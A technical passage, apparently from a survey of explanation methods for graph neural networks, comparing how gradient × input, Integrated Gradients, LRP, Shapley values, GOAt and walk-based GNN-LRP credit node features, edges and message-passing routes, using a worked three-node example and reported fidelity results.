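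The edges received scores only because each one had a feature recording whether it was virtual. Without that feature, a heatmap would mark the sick neighbour but not the edge to it.

### Equally good causes

A node can combine its neighbours' messages by adding them, averaging them or taking the maximum. A sum or average sends gradient and relevance back to every neighbour. A maximum depends only on the largest message, so a small change to any other message has no effect.

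In one of the infection graphs, a healthy person had two sick neighbours, either of whom was enough to cause the infection. All three methods credited only one neighbour when the network used max pooling, but both when it used sum pooling. However, the network with sum pooling made a wrong prediction for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that even small contributions can add up to a wrong answer in a large neighbourhood.

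The function max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 0.9), with baseline (0, 0), shows which methods share the problem. Gradient × input and IG both give scores of 1 and 0, because x₁ is larger along the whole path from the baseline. Occlusion gives 0.1 and 0, because either input can almost fully replace the other. Only the Shapley value gives the inputs similar scores, 0.55 and 0.45, reflecting that they are almost equally good causes.

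One existing fix for LRP replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, which spreads relevance over all the neighbours. In a large neighbourhood, much of that relevance can go to unimportant nodes. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest instead searching for the neighbours that would have led to a similar prediction if the network had chosen them as the maximum, and dividing the relevance among them.

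In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in the readout. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. They therefore knew which atoms each prediction depended on. When the readout took a maximum over the nodes and a molecule contained several copies of the motif, the gradients reached only one copy. A second readout, which used products instead of the maximum, avoided this, but its output stayed flat at 1 once it had detected a motif, so the gradient was zero and gradient × input failed. IG ranked the motif atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 networks with the second readout, but for only one with the maximum.

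Convolutional networks also use max pooling, but they take the maximum over adjacent image patches, so the omission is as easy to overlook as a shift of credit between similar pixels.

### A node that passes messages on

The infection network had one layer, so every source of infection was a direct neighbour of the person it infected. With two or more layers, a node can also relay messages between other nodes.

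Gradient methods can account for the messages nodes exchange, because the chain rule sums over every path from an input to the output. *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* (Xie and Lu, 2019) argues that they cannot, although its own general formula includes this sum. According to the paper, the inputs of an image network are independent of each other while the nodes of a GCN are correlated, so existing methods recover only what the classified node's own features contribute. That happens only if an implementation treats each node as a separate sample and differentiates its prediction with respect to its own features alone. Differentiating with respect to the whole feature table X gives a score to every node whose messages can reach the classified node.

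The three-node line confirms this. With node 3's final value as the output again and both edges present, gradient × input gives:

- node 1: ab·x₁ = 4
- node 2: 2b·x₂ = 2
- node 3: (b² + 1)·x₃ = 0

The scores sum to the output, 6, and the largest belongs to a node two steps away.

Setting node 2's feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 4, a drop of 2 that matches its score. Deleting node 2 along with its edges lowers the output to 0, because node 1 reaches node 3 only through node 2, so the deletion also removes node 1's contribution of 4. Node 2's score measures what its initial feature contributes, but not its role in passing on node 1's message.

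Comparing methods would not reveal the omission, because the output is linear in the features. IG with a zero baseline, basic LRP, occlusion of features and the Shapley value with absent features set to zero therefore all give scores of 4, 2 and 0. If node 2's feature were 0, they would all give the node a score of 0, even though deleting it would reduce the output to 0.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) contains the general form of this result. In a linear GNN that sums its messages and has no bias terms, the output equals the sum of gradient × input over all nodes, and each node's gradient is a sum over the paths that start at that node. Gradient × input therefore assigns a path's whole contribution to its first node and none to the nodes it passes through.

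*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) unrolls this computation into a tree. The classified node is at the root, the nodes that send it messages are one level down, and the nodes that send messages to those are at the bottom. A node can appear several times. In the tree for node 3, node 2 appears once in the middle level and twice at the bottom. Gradient × input adds up the two bottom copies, which contribute 1 each, and leaves out the middle copy, which carries node 1's value.

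Baldassarre and Azizpour propose combining relevance from several layers so that important connections appear in the intermediate steps. In the three-node line, LRP assigns the following relevance at each stage.

| Stage | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node features | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the first layer | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The middle row shows the relay, where node 2 holds 5 units of relevance, 4 of which came from node 1. Adding up the rows doesn't work, though, because the route that stays at node 2 for one layer and then moves to node 3 counts in both of the first two rows. Node 2 would get 7, more than the whole output. Methods that score whole routes avoid this double counting, and a later section covers them.

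In a graph, removing a node's features and removing the node are different changes, and both are realistic. In an image, removing a pixel naturally means setting it to zero, because nobody asks what the network would predict if the pixel's place in the grid did not exist. The blackened pixel keeps that place, and the convolutions still carry its neighbours' values across it.

In some GNNs, zeroing a node's features has the same effect as deleting the node. In the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, each message is the product of a sender term, a receiver term and an edge term, so a node whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive messages, provided that no bias term is positive. Messages in the three-node line are not products of this kind, and neither are those in a standard GCN or GIN, where a node with zero features still collects its neighbours' messages and passes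 them on.

How much the omission matters depends on the task. He, Mishne and colleagues used a version of the infection problem in which a four-layer network predicts how far a target person is from the nearest infected person. Their random graphs had 1,000 people, 50 of them infected. The correct explanation for a prediction is the path from the infected person to the target, including the healthy people in between. Scores for node features can mark the infected person at the start of the path, but they do not measure how much the prediction depends on the healthy people who connect that person to the target.

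### A narrower question

The score of 2 still correctly measures how much node 2's features contribute when the graph is fixed. It also takes the graph into account, because the gradients here are ab, 2b and b² + 1, which all depend on the edges. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 would lower node 1's score from 4 to 0. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) therefore goes too far in stating that sensitivity analysis cannot exploit the topology of a graph.

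Some researchers want this kind of answer. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) examines how climate and land use affect the number of interactions between plants and pollinators, using a French citizen-science dataset of about 500,000 observed interactions. Climate and land use are node features, and the observed network stays fixed while they vary, so a node's role in relaying messages doesn't matter for this question. *GRAFT* (2026) also uses attribution to find the features a GNN relies on across a whole dataset. On the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, its fidelity was higher with IG than with gradient × input for all four architectures it compared.

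A method that measures a suitable quantity can still give wrong results. Anakok and colleagues tested the methods on simulated networks in which they knew each feature's effect. In a simple case with six real features and 50 noise features, IG always ranked the real features above the noise, and gradient × input nearly always did. But IG gave the wrong sign to every feature with a negative effect, and gradient × input did so for almost all of them, while the gradient alone got every sign right. One likely reason is that multiplying by a feature's value makes the score's sign depend on the sign of that value as well as the direction of the effect, and these features had negative values about half the time.

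When a feature's effect differed between groups of nodes, no method reliably identified the sign of the effect. In the most realistic simulation, with 83 plant groups, all the methods were close to chance at separating real features from noise. The ground truth was the process that generated the data, so some of these failures may come from what the network learned rather than from the attribution scores.

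Chemists often care more about whether an atom is present than about its features. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a GNN to predict how well molecules dissolve in water, and LRP gave positive relevance to OH groups on the outside of the molecules, in line with chemical knowledge. They then altered one molecule step by step, turning single carbon–oxygen bonds into double ones and removing the oxygen atoms that LRP had marked. Its predicted solubility fell from 0.66 to −2.4 on a logarithmic scale.

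This is one hand-picked molecule, and its marked atoms are at the ends of chains, where relaying matters least. Node 1 is also at an end of the three-node line, and deleting it lowers the output by 4, which equals its score. A carbon atom that joins two halves of a molecule is more like node 2, and its score could be small even if the prediction depended on that connection.

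## What the scores add up to when the graph is also an input

Scores for node features leave out a node's role in passing on information from other nodes because edges are not among the scored inputs. An obvious remedy is to score the edges too. IG can do this and remain complete, but the feature scores then change, even though the network and its prediction stay the same.

### The total when the graph is fixed

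If the adjacency matrix A stays fixed, a GNN is an ordinary function of its node features X. The completeness proof for IG then carries over unchanged:

sum of feature scores = f(X, A) − f(X′, A)

The scores add up to f(X, A) − f(X′, A), the change in the model's output when the features go from their baseline X′ to their real values X on the same graph A. The total therefore leaves out f(X′, A), the model's output on that graph with baseline features.

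In the three-node line 1–2–3, that omitted output is zero because the network has no biases. Suppose instead that the first layer adds a bias of 1 at every node. The output gains b + 1 and rises from 6 to 8. IG with a zero baseline still gives the features scores of 4, 2 and 0, which sum to 6. Node 3's own bias supplies 1 of the missing 2, and node 2's bias supplies the other 1 through edge b. Deleting edge b would remove the contribution from node 2's bias even if every feature were zero. The output of a network with biases can therefore depend on how many neighbours a node has, independently of their features, and the feature scores omit that contribution.

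In some tasks, all the information is in the graph's structure. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) uses four synthetic benchmarks in which all nodes have the same features. In one of them, BA-2Motifs, the network must tell whether a random graph has a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached to it. With the average features as the baseline, X equals X′ and IG gives every node a score of zero. Completeness holds, since the total is also zero, but the scores contain no information about the prediction. A zero baseline would produce non-zero node scores that depend on the graph, but the edges that form the house would still get no scores.

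### Biases

Whether gradient × input is complete also depends on the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that its scores sum to f(x) itself in any ReLU network without biases, because multiplying all the inputs of such a network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. With the graph fixed, the proof covers a GCN or GIN without biases, since the weights on the neighbours do not depend on the features. It does not cover GAT, whose attention weights change when the features are scaled.

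For a ReLU network with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret show that the accounts balance only with a second sum:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the bⱼ are the biases of all the neurons. In the three-node line with biases, the first sum is 4 + 2 + 0. The second is 0 + 1 + 1 for the biases at nodes 1, 2 and 3, which brings the total to 8. The running averages in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. A network whose layers have no bias parameters may therefore still fail the condition.

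They recommend reporting the bias terms as part of the explanation. Even a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, so D scores cannot summarise it. They tested the idea on image networks, where each bias term has a position in the picture. In a GNN each bias term belongs to a node and a layer, so a similar display is possible. The display would show the extra 1 at node 2, where the bias enters, but not on the edge that delivers it.

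IG avoids the second sum by subtracting the output at the baseline. *GRAFT* shows that in a linear one-layer GCN, the bias equals this baseline output and cancels. How well the remainder accounts for the prediction depends on how neutral the baseline is. The hand-built chemical networks of Matuszek and colleagues have no positive biases, so they predict exactly 0 when all atom and bond features are zero, and the IG scores for atoms and bonds add up to the whole output. Training does not guarantee a baseline output of 0. In a trained network, f(0, A) can differ between molecules, so the IG scores may add up to different totals for two molecules with the same prediction.

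### Scores for the edges

To give the edges scores, treat their weights a and b as inputs and hold the features at (4, 1, 0). The output of the line, without biases again, is

f = 4ab + 2b

Gradient × input scores edge a at 4b = 4 and edge b at 4a + 2 = 6. The scores sum to 10, but removing both edges lowers the output by only 6, from 6 to 0. The excess comes from the term 4ab, which is 0 if either edge is missing, so the method credits its full value to each edge.

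In a deeper linear GNN that sums its messages, gradient × input also counts a route's contribution once for every edge the route crosses, so a signal that crosses five edges counts five times. Gradient × input is complete for features because scaling the features scales the output in proportion. Scaling all the edge weights does not, so the same argument fails for edges.

Deleting one edge at a time gives the same two numbers here. The output drops from 6 to 2 without edge a, and from 6 to 0 without edge b. *EiG-Search* (2024) uses this score to rank edges before it searches for an important subgraph. Its formula divides the change in output by the change in edge weight. He, Mishne and colleagues show that this is plain edge occlusion when the method removes a single edge from an unweighted graph. Each number correctly measures the effect of one deletion, but the two don't sum to the output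 because the deletions overlap.

IG removes the double counting. Its path raises both weights together from 0 to 1, so at point t each equals t. The slope is 4t with respect to a and 4t + 2 with respect to b. Averaged over the path, these give scores of 2 and 4, which sum to 6. IG splits the term 4ab evenly between the two edges and assigns the term 2b to b alone.

The baseline for these scores is a graph with the same nodes and no edges, so the scores add up to the output minus the output on that edgeless graph. If node 3's feature were 3 instead of 0, the output would be 12, but the edge scores would sum to 9, because the output would still be 3 with no edges, from node 3's own feature.

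This calculation also needs a network that accepts an edge weight such as 0.4. A network that sums its messages can multiply each message by the weight. In a GCN, the weight can be applied before or after degree normalisation, and Di Mauro and colleagues find that each version of edge IG is complete only for its own path.

### Scores for features and edges together

IG can also score features and edges together, starting from zero features and no edges. All the inputs rise together, so IG splits each term's value equally among its variable factors. The term ab·x₁ equals 4 and has three variable factors, which get 4/3 each. The term 2b·x₂ equals 2 and has two, which get 1 each. Node 1's feature therefore gets 4/3, node 2's feature gets 1, edge a gets 4/3, and edge b, which appears in both terms, gets 4/3 + 1 = 7/3. Node 3's feature is zero and scores zero under every method.

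| Method and inputs scored | x₁ | x₂ | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, features | 4 | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| Gradient × input, edges | – | – | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient × input, both | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| IG, features | 4 | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| IG, edges | – | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| IG, both | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 6 |

All three IG results are complete, and in this example they have the same total. But node 1's feature has a score of 4 when the edges are background and 4/3 when they are inputs, even though removing that feature lowers the output by 4 in either case.

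The three results correspond to different paths between the same two endpoints. Each path starts with zero features and no edges. If the features rise first, the output stays at 0 because nothing can reach node 3, and the edges then receive all 6. If the edges rise first, the output stays at 0 because there is nothing to carry, and the features then receive all 6. If everything rises together, the features receive 7/3 and the edges 11/3. Completeness holds for every path, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these results. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which uses a path that follows cause and effect among the inputs, proves completeness with the same theorem of calculus and notes that the result does not depend on which causal graph sets the path.

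Joint scores also shrink with distance from the output. In a network like this one, if a feature reaches the output across m different edges, its contribution is split equally between the feature and those edges, so the feature is credited with 1/(m + 1) of it. Node 1 is two edges away and gets a third, while node 2 is one edge away and gets half. This can reverse a ranking. If node 1's feature were 2.5 instead of 4, it would contribute 2.5 to the output and node 2's would contribute 2, so IG on features would rank node 1 first. The joint scores would be about 0.83 and 1, which would rank node 2 first. Someone comparing atoms in a molecule would probably not want the ranking to depend on how many bonds share the credit.

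Images don't have a similar problem, because nobody counts the links between adjacent pixels as inputs. On a graph, researchers have to choose what to count as an input, and they need to state that choice with any heatmap of joint scores, just as they need to state the baseline.

Even when the inputs and baseline are agreed, a complete set of scores can mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are below 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. IG from zero gives scores of (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points, yet x₂ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the path from the baseline lies where x₂ has the larger slope. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method with one score per input can both be complete and depend only on the linear formula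 that applies at the input.

Matuszek and colleagues traced a similar effect in a chemical network. For two molecules, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than some of the atoms in it. Changing only that carbon's features, anywhere between zero and their real values, did not change the prediction. But IG raises all the atoms' features together. Near the point on the path where the network begins to detect the motif, the carbon's message slightly increases a neighbour's activation, so the gradient is briefly positive and adds to the carbon's score. Another of their 14 networks gave imperfect IG scores for about 15% of molecules. They could also make the effect much worse by adding redundant messages to a network without changing its predictions on real molecules.

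Before comparing atoms in their tests, the researchers also dropped the scores for bonds and summed the absolute values of the scores over each atom's features. Both steps are reasonable for ranking atoms, but after either one, the scores need not add up to the output, so they are no longer a complete account of it. Di Mauro and colleagues write that completeness "does not certify individual edge scores".

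### GOAt: expanding the output into products

The shares in the line example came from writing the output as a sum of products and dividing each product among its factors. *GOAt* (Graph Output Attribution; Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general method for GNNs that needs no integral or training.

The starting example is the product 10·A₁₁·A₁₂·A₂₃, where each A is an entry of the adjacency matrix and equals 1. If any entry becomes 0, so does the product, so all three are equally necessary and each receives 10/3. An entry's score is the sum of its shares over every product that contains it. For the line graph, with features and self-loops held constant, these sums are 2 for edge a and 4 for edge b, the same as IG on edges. If the features are also treated as variables, the sums equal the joint IG scores.

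The match with IG depends on each factor appearing only once. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that IG with a zero baseline divides a product among its variables in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at the point (2, 2), IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it half. On the line graph, the two methods differ on the term b²·x₃, the route from node 3 to node 2 and back. If x₃ were 3, joint IG would give 2 to the edge and 1 to the feature, and the Shapley value would give each 1.5.

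GOAt uses both rules. Its first formula gives equal shares to the distinct variables in a product, which is the Shapley rule. Its final formula counts how often each variable occurs, which is the IG rule. Lu and colleagues justify the switch by proving that products with repeated entries become negligible as the number of nodes grows. But the proof counts every possible sequence of nodes, including those that cross missing edges and contribute nothing, which are common because most real graphs are sparse. The molecules in their Mutagenicity dataset, for example, average about 30 atoms and 31 bonds. In a three-layer network on a long chain of nodes with self-loops, 27 routes lead to each interior node, and 7 of them repeat an entry, usually a self-loop. That proportion stays at about a quarter however long the chain is. Their experiments suggest the method works on small graphs anyway, but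 the theorem does not explain why.

#### ReLU and biases

A network with ReLU is not a plain sum of products, so GOAt records the ratio of each neuron's output to its input, which is 1 if the ReLU passes the value and 0 if it blocks it. These ratios, called activation patterns, become extra factors in the products. In a GCN with three message-passing layers and a two-layer classifier, a full product contains three adjacency entries, one feature and four activation patterns, and each of these eight receives an eighth of the product.

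Because an activation pattern is not an input, GOAt divides the pattern's share of the score equally among the inputs that could have influenced the neuron. These are the node's own non-zero features and all edges within as many steps of the node as there have been layers so far. Lu and colleagues call this an approximation, because the exact influence of each input on a ReLU is hard to determine.

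The line graph shows that the approximation can change edge scores when a component with no effect on the output is added. If a ReLU follows the first layer, the network still computes the same function for all non-negative features and weights, because every value reaching the ReLU is positive. IG on edges still gives 2 and 4. In GOAt, the product 4ab now has a third factor, the activation pattern at node 2. GOAt assigns 4/3 to this factor, then splits that amount equally between edges a and b. It also assigns half the value of each of the two routes from x₂ to an activation pattern and redistributes those shares. The scores become 2.25 for a and 3.75 for b, which still sum to 6. IG scores cannot change in this way because they depend only on the function that the network computes.

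Biases add products that begin at a bias instead of a feature, like the extra b in the line with biases. They also make some neurons active even when every input is zero. GOAt therefore computes the output with all features and adjacency entries at zero, calculates how much credit each edge would receive from the activation patterns in that computation, and subtracts it. After this correction, the feature and edge scores together sum to f(A, X) − f(0, 0), which is completeness relative to an empty graph with all features at zero.

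In their experiments, Lu and colleagues score only the edges and treat the node features as constants, so the edges receive the share that the features would have received. For a GCN, each scored edge is an entry in the degree-normalised adjacency matrix. Removing an edge from the graph would also change the weights of the other edges at its two ends, and the shares do not include that effect.

#### Fidelity results

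On GCNs trained on BA-2Motifs and two molecular datasets, GOAt had higher deletion fidelity than six other explainers at every level of sparsity tested. Deletion fidelity here is the drop in predicted probability after removing the top edges. RCExplainer, which is designed to maximise fidelity, came second. GOAt's explanations were also consistent across graphs. When it marked 30% of the edges in each BA-2Motifs graph, three distinct subgraphs covered all the graphs of one class, and they showed that the network recognised the house motif.

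Those six explainers search for a subgraph or train an auxiliary model to do so. Neither IG nor gradient × input on edges was among them. GOAt assigns the same shares as IG whenever the activation patterns play no part, so comparing the two would show whether GOAt's expansion improves on IG or only computes something similar without an integral.

### Graph-based Integrated Gradients

GOAt keeps the zero baseline but replaces the integral. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) replaces IG's straight-line path. It argues that a straight line makes no sense on a graph, where the shortest route between two nodes runs along edges and may not be unique.

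To explain the prediction for a node x, their method takes another node b as the baseline, chosen from the nodes farthest from x. If several are equally far, it picks the one whose shortest paths to x have the greatest entropy, a measure built from the number of edges at each node along the way. It then follows every shortest path from b to x. At each step it multiplies the change in a feature, from one node to the next, by the gradient at the earlier node's features. In their notation, with γ for a path and Γ for the set of shortest paths, the score of feature j is

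Σ over paths γ in Γ of (1/|γ|) · Σ over steps i of [X(γᵢ₊₁) − X(γᵢ)]ⱼ · ∂F(X(γᵢ), A)/∂xⱼ

The straight line in ordinary IG is well defined on graph data because it scales the feature table, an array of real numbers, and does not travel between nodes. This weakens the objection to it, although the intermediate feature values may still be unrealistic. Stepping through the features of actual nodes avoids that problem, but the adjacency matrix A stays fixed in the formula. The graph determines which feature vectors the path visits, but the edges receive no scores, and the method does not measure what the output would be without them.

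Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not complete in the usual sense and instead prove a "path-wise" version of completeness. In the proof, the scores sum to the change in F from the start to the end of each path, added up over all the paths. All the paths share the same endpoints, so with two shortest paths the scores sum to twice the difference in output.

The proof does not quite match the definition, because the proof leaves out the factor 1/|γ|. All the shortest paths have the same length, so if there are p of them with k steps each, the scores defined this way add up to p/k times the difference in output. On the three-node line, a single path of two steps leads from node 1 to node 3, so the scores would add up to half the difference, even though the paper states that one path recovers ordinary completeness. Dividing by the number of paths instead of their length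 would fix this and give the average over paths that the text describes.

The size of the steps is a separate problem. The proof of completeness integrates along each path, using a theorem of calculus that applies to infinitely small steps, but the definition evaluates the gradient only once per edge. In a citation network, moving from one paper to the next can change many word features at once, and the gradient at the first paper may poorly predict the resulting change in the model's output. The result is exact for a linear function, but otherwise it has an error that the method can't control, because the graph fixes the number of steps.

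The scores could still rank nodes usefully, so experiments are needed to check. Simpson and colleagues trained three-layer GCNs on four synthetic graphs built around known house or circle motifs. In two of the graphs, connected nodes tended to have similar features and labels (homophily), and in the other two they tended to differ. The researchers rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, marked nodes above 0.8 as important, and measured fidelity by setting those nodes' features to zero. They also computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both the motif and the explanation divided by the number in at least one of them. For comparison, they used ordinary IG with three baselines: zeros, uniform random values, and the input plus Gaussian noise.

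| Dataset | Fidelity, graph-based IG | Fidelity, best ordinary IG | Jaccard, graph-based IG | Jaccard, best ordinary IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, similar neighbours | 0.0233 | 0.0212 | 0.1045 | 0.0067 |
| House, dissimilar neighbours | 0.0557 | 0.0339 | 0.1045 | 0.0172 |
| Circle, similar neighbours | 0.0422 | 0.0190 | 0.2150 | 0.0591 |
| Circle, dissimilar neighbours | 0.0114 | −0.0246 | 0.2291 | 0.0614 |

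The Jaccard results are stronger. Graph-based IG's explanations overlapped with the true motif several times as much as those from any version of ordinary IG. The overlap was still low, between 10% and 23%, so most nodes that appeared in either the explanation or the motif did not appear in both.

The results on real citation networks are harder to interpret. Graph-based IG had higher fidelity than ordinary IG with the Gaussian baseline on PubMed (0.0177 against 0.0027) and CiteSeer (0.0132 against 0.0042), but lower fidelity on Cora (0.0067 against 0.0079). It also marked more nodes, about 22% against 7% on PubMed and 1.7 to 2 times as many on the other two networks. Removing more nodes tends to change the output more, so part of its advantage on PubMed and CiteSeer may come from the larger explanations. On Cora, Gaussian IG did slightly better while removing half as many nodes. The explanations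 differed less in size in the synthetic tests, so that comparison is fairer.

The choice of baseline made a large difference to ordinary IG. With a baseline of zeros, its fidelity was negative on all four synthetic graphs and on the citation networks, meaning that removing its top nodes made the network more confident on average. With the Gaussian baseline, the scores add up only to the difference between the output for a node's features and the output for a noisy copy of them. Both versions are complete, but their scores add up to such different quantities that agreement between them would be surprising.

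### Removing the integration error

Completeness is guaranteed only for the exact integral, which software approximates with a sum. For joint scores on the line graph, the output along the path is 4t³ + 2t², so the scores should total 6. One-step IG with the gradient taken at the end of the path is the same as gradient × input, and it gives 16. Twenty equal steps give 6.405 if the gradient is taken at the end of each step, and 5.9975 if it is taken at the middle. The gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output is easy to measure, and *GNN-VIEW* (2026) measures it for a graph-based weather model with increasing numbers of steps.

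*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by changing the network. The Aumann–Shapley value is the game-theoretic rule that IG implements with its straight path. The paper's framework, APEX, uses the fact that a polynomial's integral exactly equals a suitable weighted average of its values at a few points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the standard way of choosing the points and weights, needs m points for a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. In the line graph, the slopes along the path have degree at most 2, so two points are enough.

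An ordinary GNN is not a polynomial, because of ReLU and normalisation. Feng and colleagues therefore build a variant of GIN, PolyGIN, in which the activation function is

σ(z) = z + θ·z²

with a learned θ, and a learned rescaling takes the place of normalisation. Each block of the network at most doubles the degree. After L blocks the output is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ in the node features, its slopes have degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, and 2ᴸ⁻¹ points suffice. Their networks have four blocks and need eight points, compared with the 20 to 300 evaluations usual for IG. With those eight, the gap in completeness fell to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic.

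The polynomial restriction had little effect on accuracy. PolyGIN was less than one percentage point below an ordinary GIN on four of five benchmarks and slightly above it on the fifth. The benchmarks included molecules, sentences represented as graphs and a synthetic node-classification task. The guarantee applies to the class score before the softmax, because the probabilities the softmax produces are not polynomials.

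APEX also had better deletion fidelity than five other methods, including IG with 50 points, but this does not show that exact integration produces better explanations. When Feng and colleagues ran ordinary numerical IG on the same PolyGIN networks, its fidelity was nearly identical to that of APEX, which they note is expected because both methods estimate the same quantity. The remaining integration error at 50 points was evidently too small to affect which nodes ranked highest. The practical gains are speed and knowing that enough points were used, which otherwise takes repeated runs to establish.

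A completeness gap near zero also does not by itself show that each score is accurate. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the integration error for the summed scores, and errors in individual scores can have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. Such cancellation cannot occur in the polynomial network, because every slope is integrated exactly.

The exact scores still cover only node features on a fixed graph, with a zero baseline, so on the three-node line they would miss node 2's role as a relay. The same mathematics could cover edges, since PolyGIN sums its messages and its output is therefore also a polynomial in the edge weights. Each message-passing step would raise the polynomial's degree by one before the activation doubled it. With four blocks that all pass messages, the degree for features and edges together would be at most 46, and 23 points would be enough. This would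 not work for a GCN, because its node-degree normalisation divides by the square root of a number that changes with the edges. An exact joint score would still divide the credit for each route among its feature and its edges, so it could not show which edges had contributed jointly.

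## Scoring walks through the graph instead of single nodes

On the three-node line, 4 of the output's 6 units come from node 1's feature crossing both edges. A method that scores features and edges one by one has to give that 4 to one of them, divide it, or count it more than once. In 2020 Schnake and colleagues proposed keeping it whole and scoring the route instead. Their unit of explanation is the walk, which starts at a node's input features and at each layer either moves along an edge or stays in place through the self-loop. Five walks end at node 3 after two layers:

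| Walk | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | ab·x₁ | 4 |
| 2→2→3 | b·x₂ | 1 |
| 2→3→3 | b·x₂ | 1 |
| 3→2→3 | b²·x₃ | 0 |
| 3→3→3 | x₃ | 0 |

The walk scores sum to the output, 6, and can be grouped to measure different things. Grouping the walks by starting node gives 4 for node 1 and 2 for node 2, which are the gradient × input scores. The walks that pass through node 2 sum to 6, which is how much the output falls when node 2 is deleted. Similarly, the walks across edge a sum to 4 and those across edge b sum to 6, which are the effects of deleting each edge. The totals for walks through a node or across an edge don't add up to the output, because a walk such as 1→2→3 is counted once for every node and edge it touches.

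The match with deletion is exact because this network is linear in its features and has no degree normalisation. Deleting a node removes the walks that pass through it and leaves the others unchanged. In a network with ReLU, removing one walk can switch off a neuron that other walks also go through. In a GCN, deleting an edge also changes the weights of the remaining edges.

### The output as a polynomial in the edges

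Schnake and colleagues derive walk scores from the way the graph enters a GNN. Every layer multiplies the node representations by the same matrix Λ, the adjacency matrix with self-loops added, so edge weights from different layers multiply each other. Let s₂ and s₃ be the weights of the self-loops at nodes 2 and 3, which the earlier formulas fixed at 1. The output of the line is then

f = ab·x₁ + s₂b·x₂ + bs₃·x₂ + b²·x₃ + s₃²·x₃

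Each term is one walk and contains two weights from Λ, one per layer. A first derivative cannot isolate such a term. The derivative of ab·x₁ with respect to either weight still contains the other, so gradient × input credited the full 4 to each edge. The second derivative with respect to both a and b is x₁. Multiplying it by a and b gives 4 once, for the pair.

Their theorem extends this to networks with ReLU. It sets two conditions on the readout and on the function that transforms each node's summed messages. Both must be piecewise linear, and both must be positively homogeneous, meaning that the output scales in proportion to the input, as it does in ReLU layers without biases. The output of a network with T message-passing layers then equals a sum over all collections of T edges, and each collection scores

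R = (1/α!) · ∂ᵀf/(∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T

The λs are the weights of the edges in the collection, including self-loops, and α! corrects for repeated edges, with a factor of m! for each edge that occurs m times. For example, the second derivative of b²·x₃ with respect to b is 2x₃, and dividing by 2! removes the extra 2.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying every entry of Λ by s multiplies the output by sᵀ. For example, halving all the weights in the line takes the output from 6 to 1.5. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the output is therefore a polynomial in the entries of Λ whose terms all have degree T. Schnake and colleagues write it as a Taylor expansion, a sum of derivatives at a reference point, and take sΛ as that point. As s shrinks to zero, the terms of order below T vanish. The terms of order above T are zero for every s, so only the terms of order T remain.

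Biases violate the second condition. With the first-layer bias of 1 from the earlier example, the line's output gains b + s₃. These terms contain one weight each, so the second-order scores still sum to 6, while the output is 8. The theorem also doesn't cover GAT, whose attention weights depend on the features through a softmax. It does cover a GCN if Λ is the degree-normalised matrix.

### GNN-LRP's backward pass

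Derivatives of order T are hard to compute in a deep network. Schnake and colleagues prove that they reduce to a chain of ordinary first derivatives if each layer has its own copy of Λ. They call this procedure GNN-GI because it nests one gradient × input step inside another. On the line, it starts with the output of 6 at node 3. In the second layer, node 3 received 5 from node 2 and 1 from itself, so the last steps 2→3 and 3→3 score 5 and 1. Of the 5 from node 2, 4 came from node 1 and 1 from node 2's own feature. The 1 from node 3 came from node 2. The walks 1→2→3, 2→2→3 and 2→3→3 therefore score 4, 1 and 1.

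Separate copies of Λ also record the order of the steps. In a three-layer version of the line, the walks 3→2→3→3 and 3→3→2→3 use the same edges, but the first reaches node 2 one step earlier.

GNN-GI inherits two weaknesses from gradient × input. It loses whatever the biases contribute, and gradients become noisy in deep networks. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each gradient × input step with an LRP step. For a GCN the rule is

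R(j, K, L, …) = Σₖ [ λ_JK · hⱼ · ŵⱼₖ / Σ λ_JK · hⱼ · ŵⱼₖ ] · R(k, L, …)

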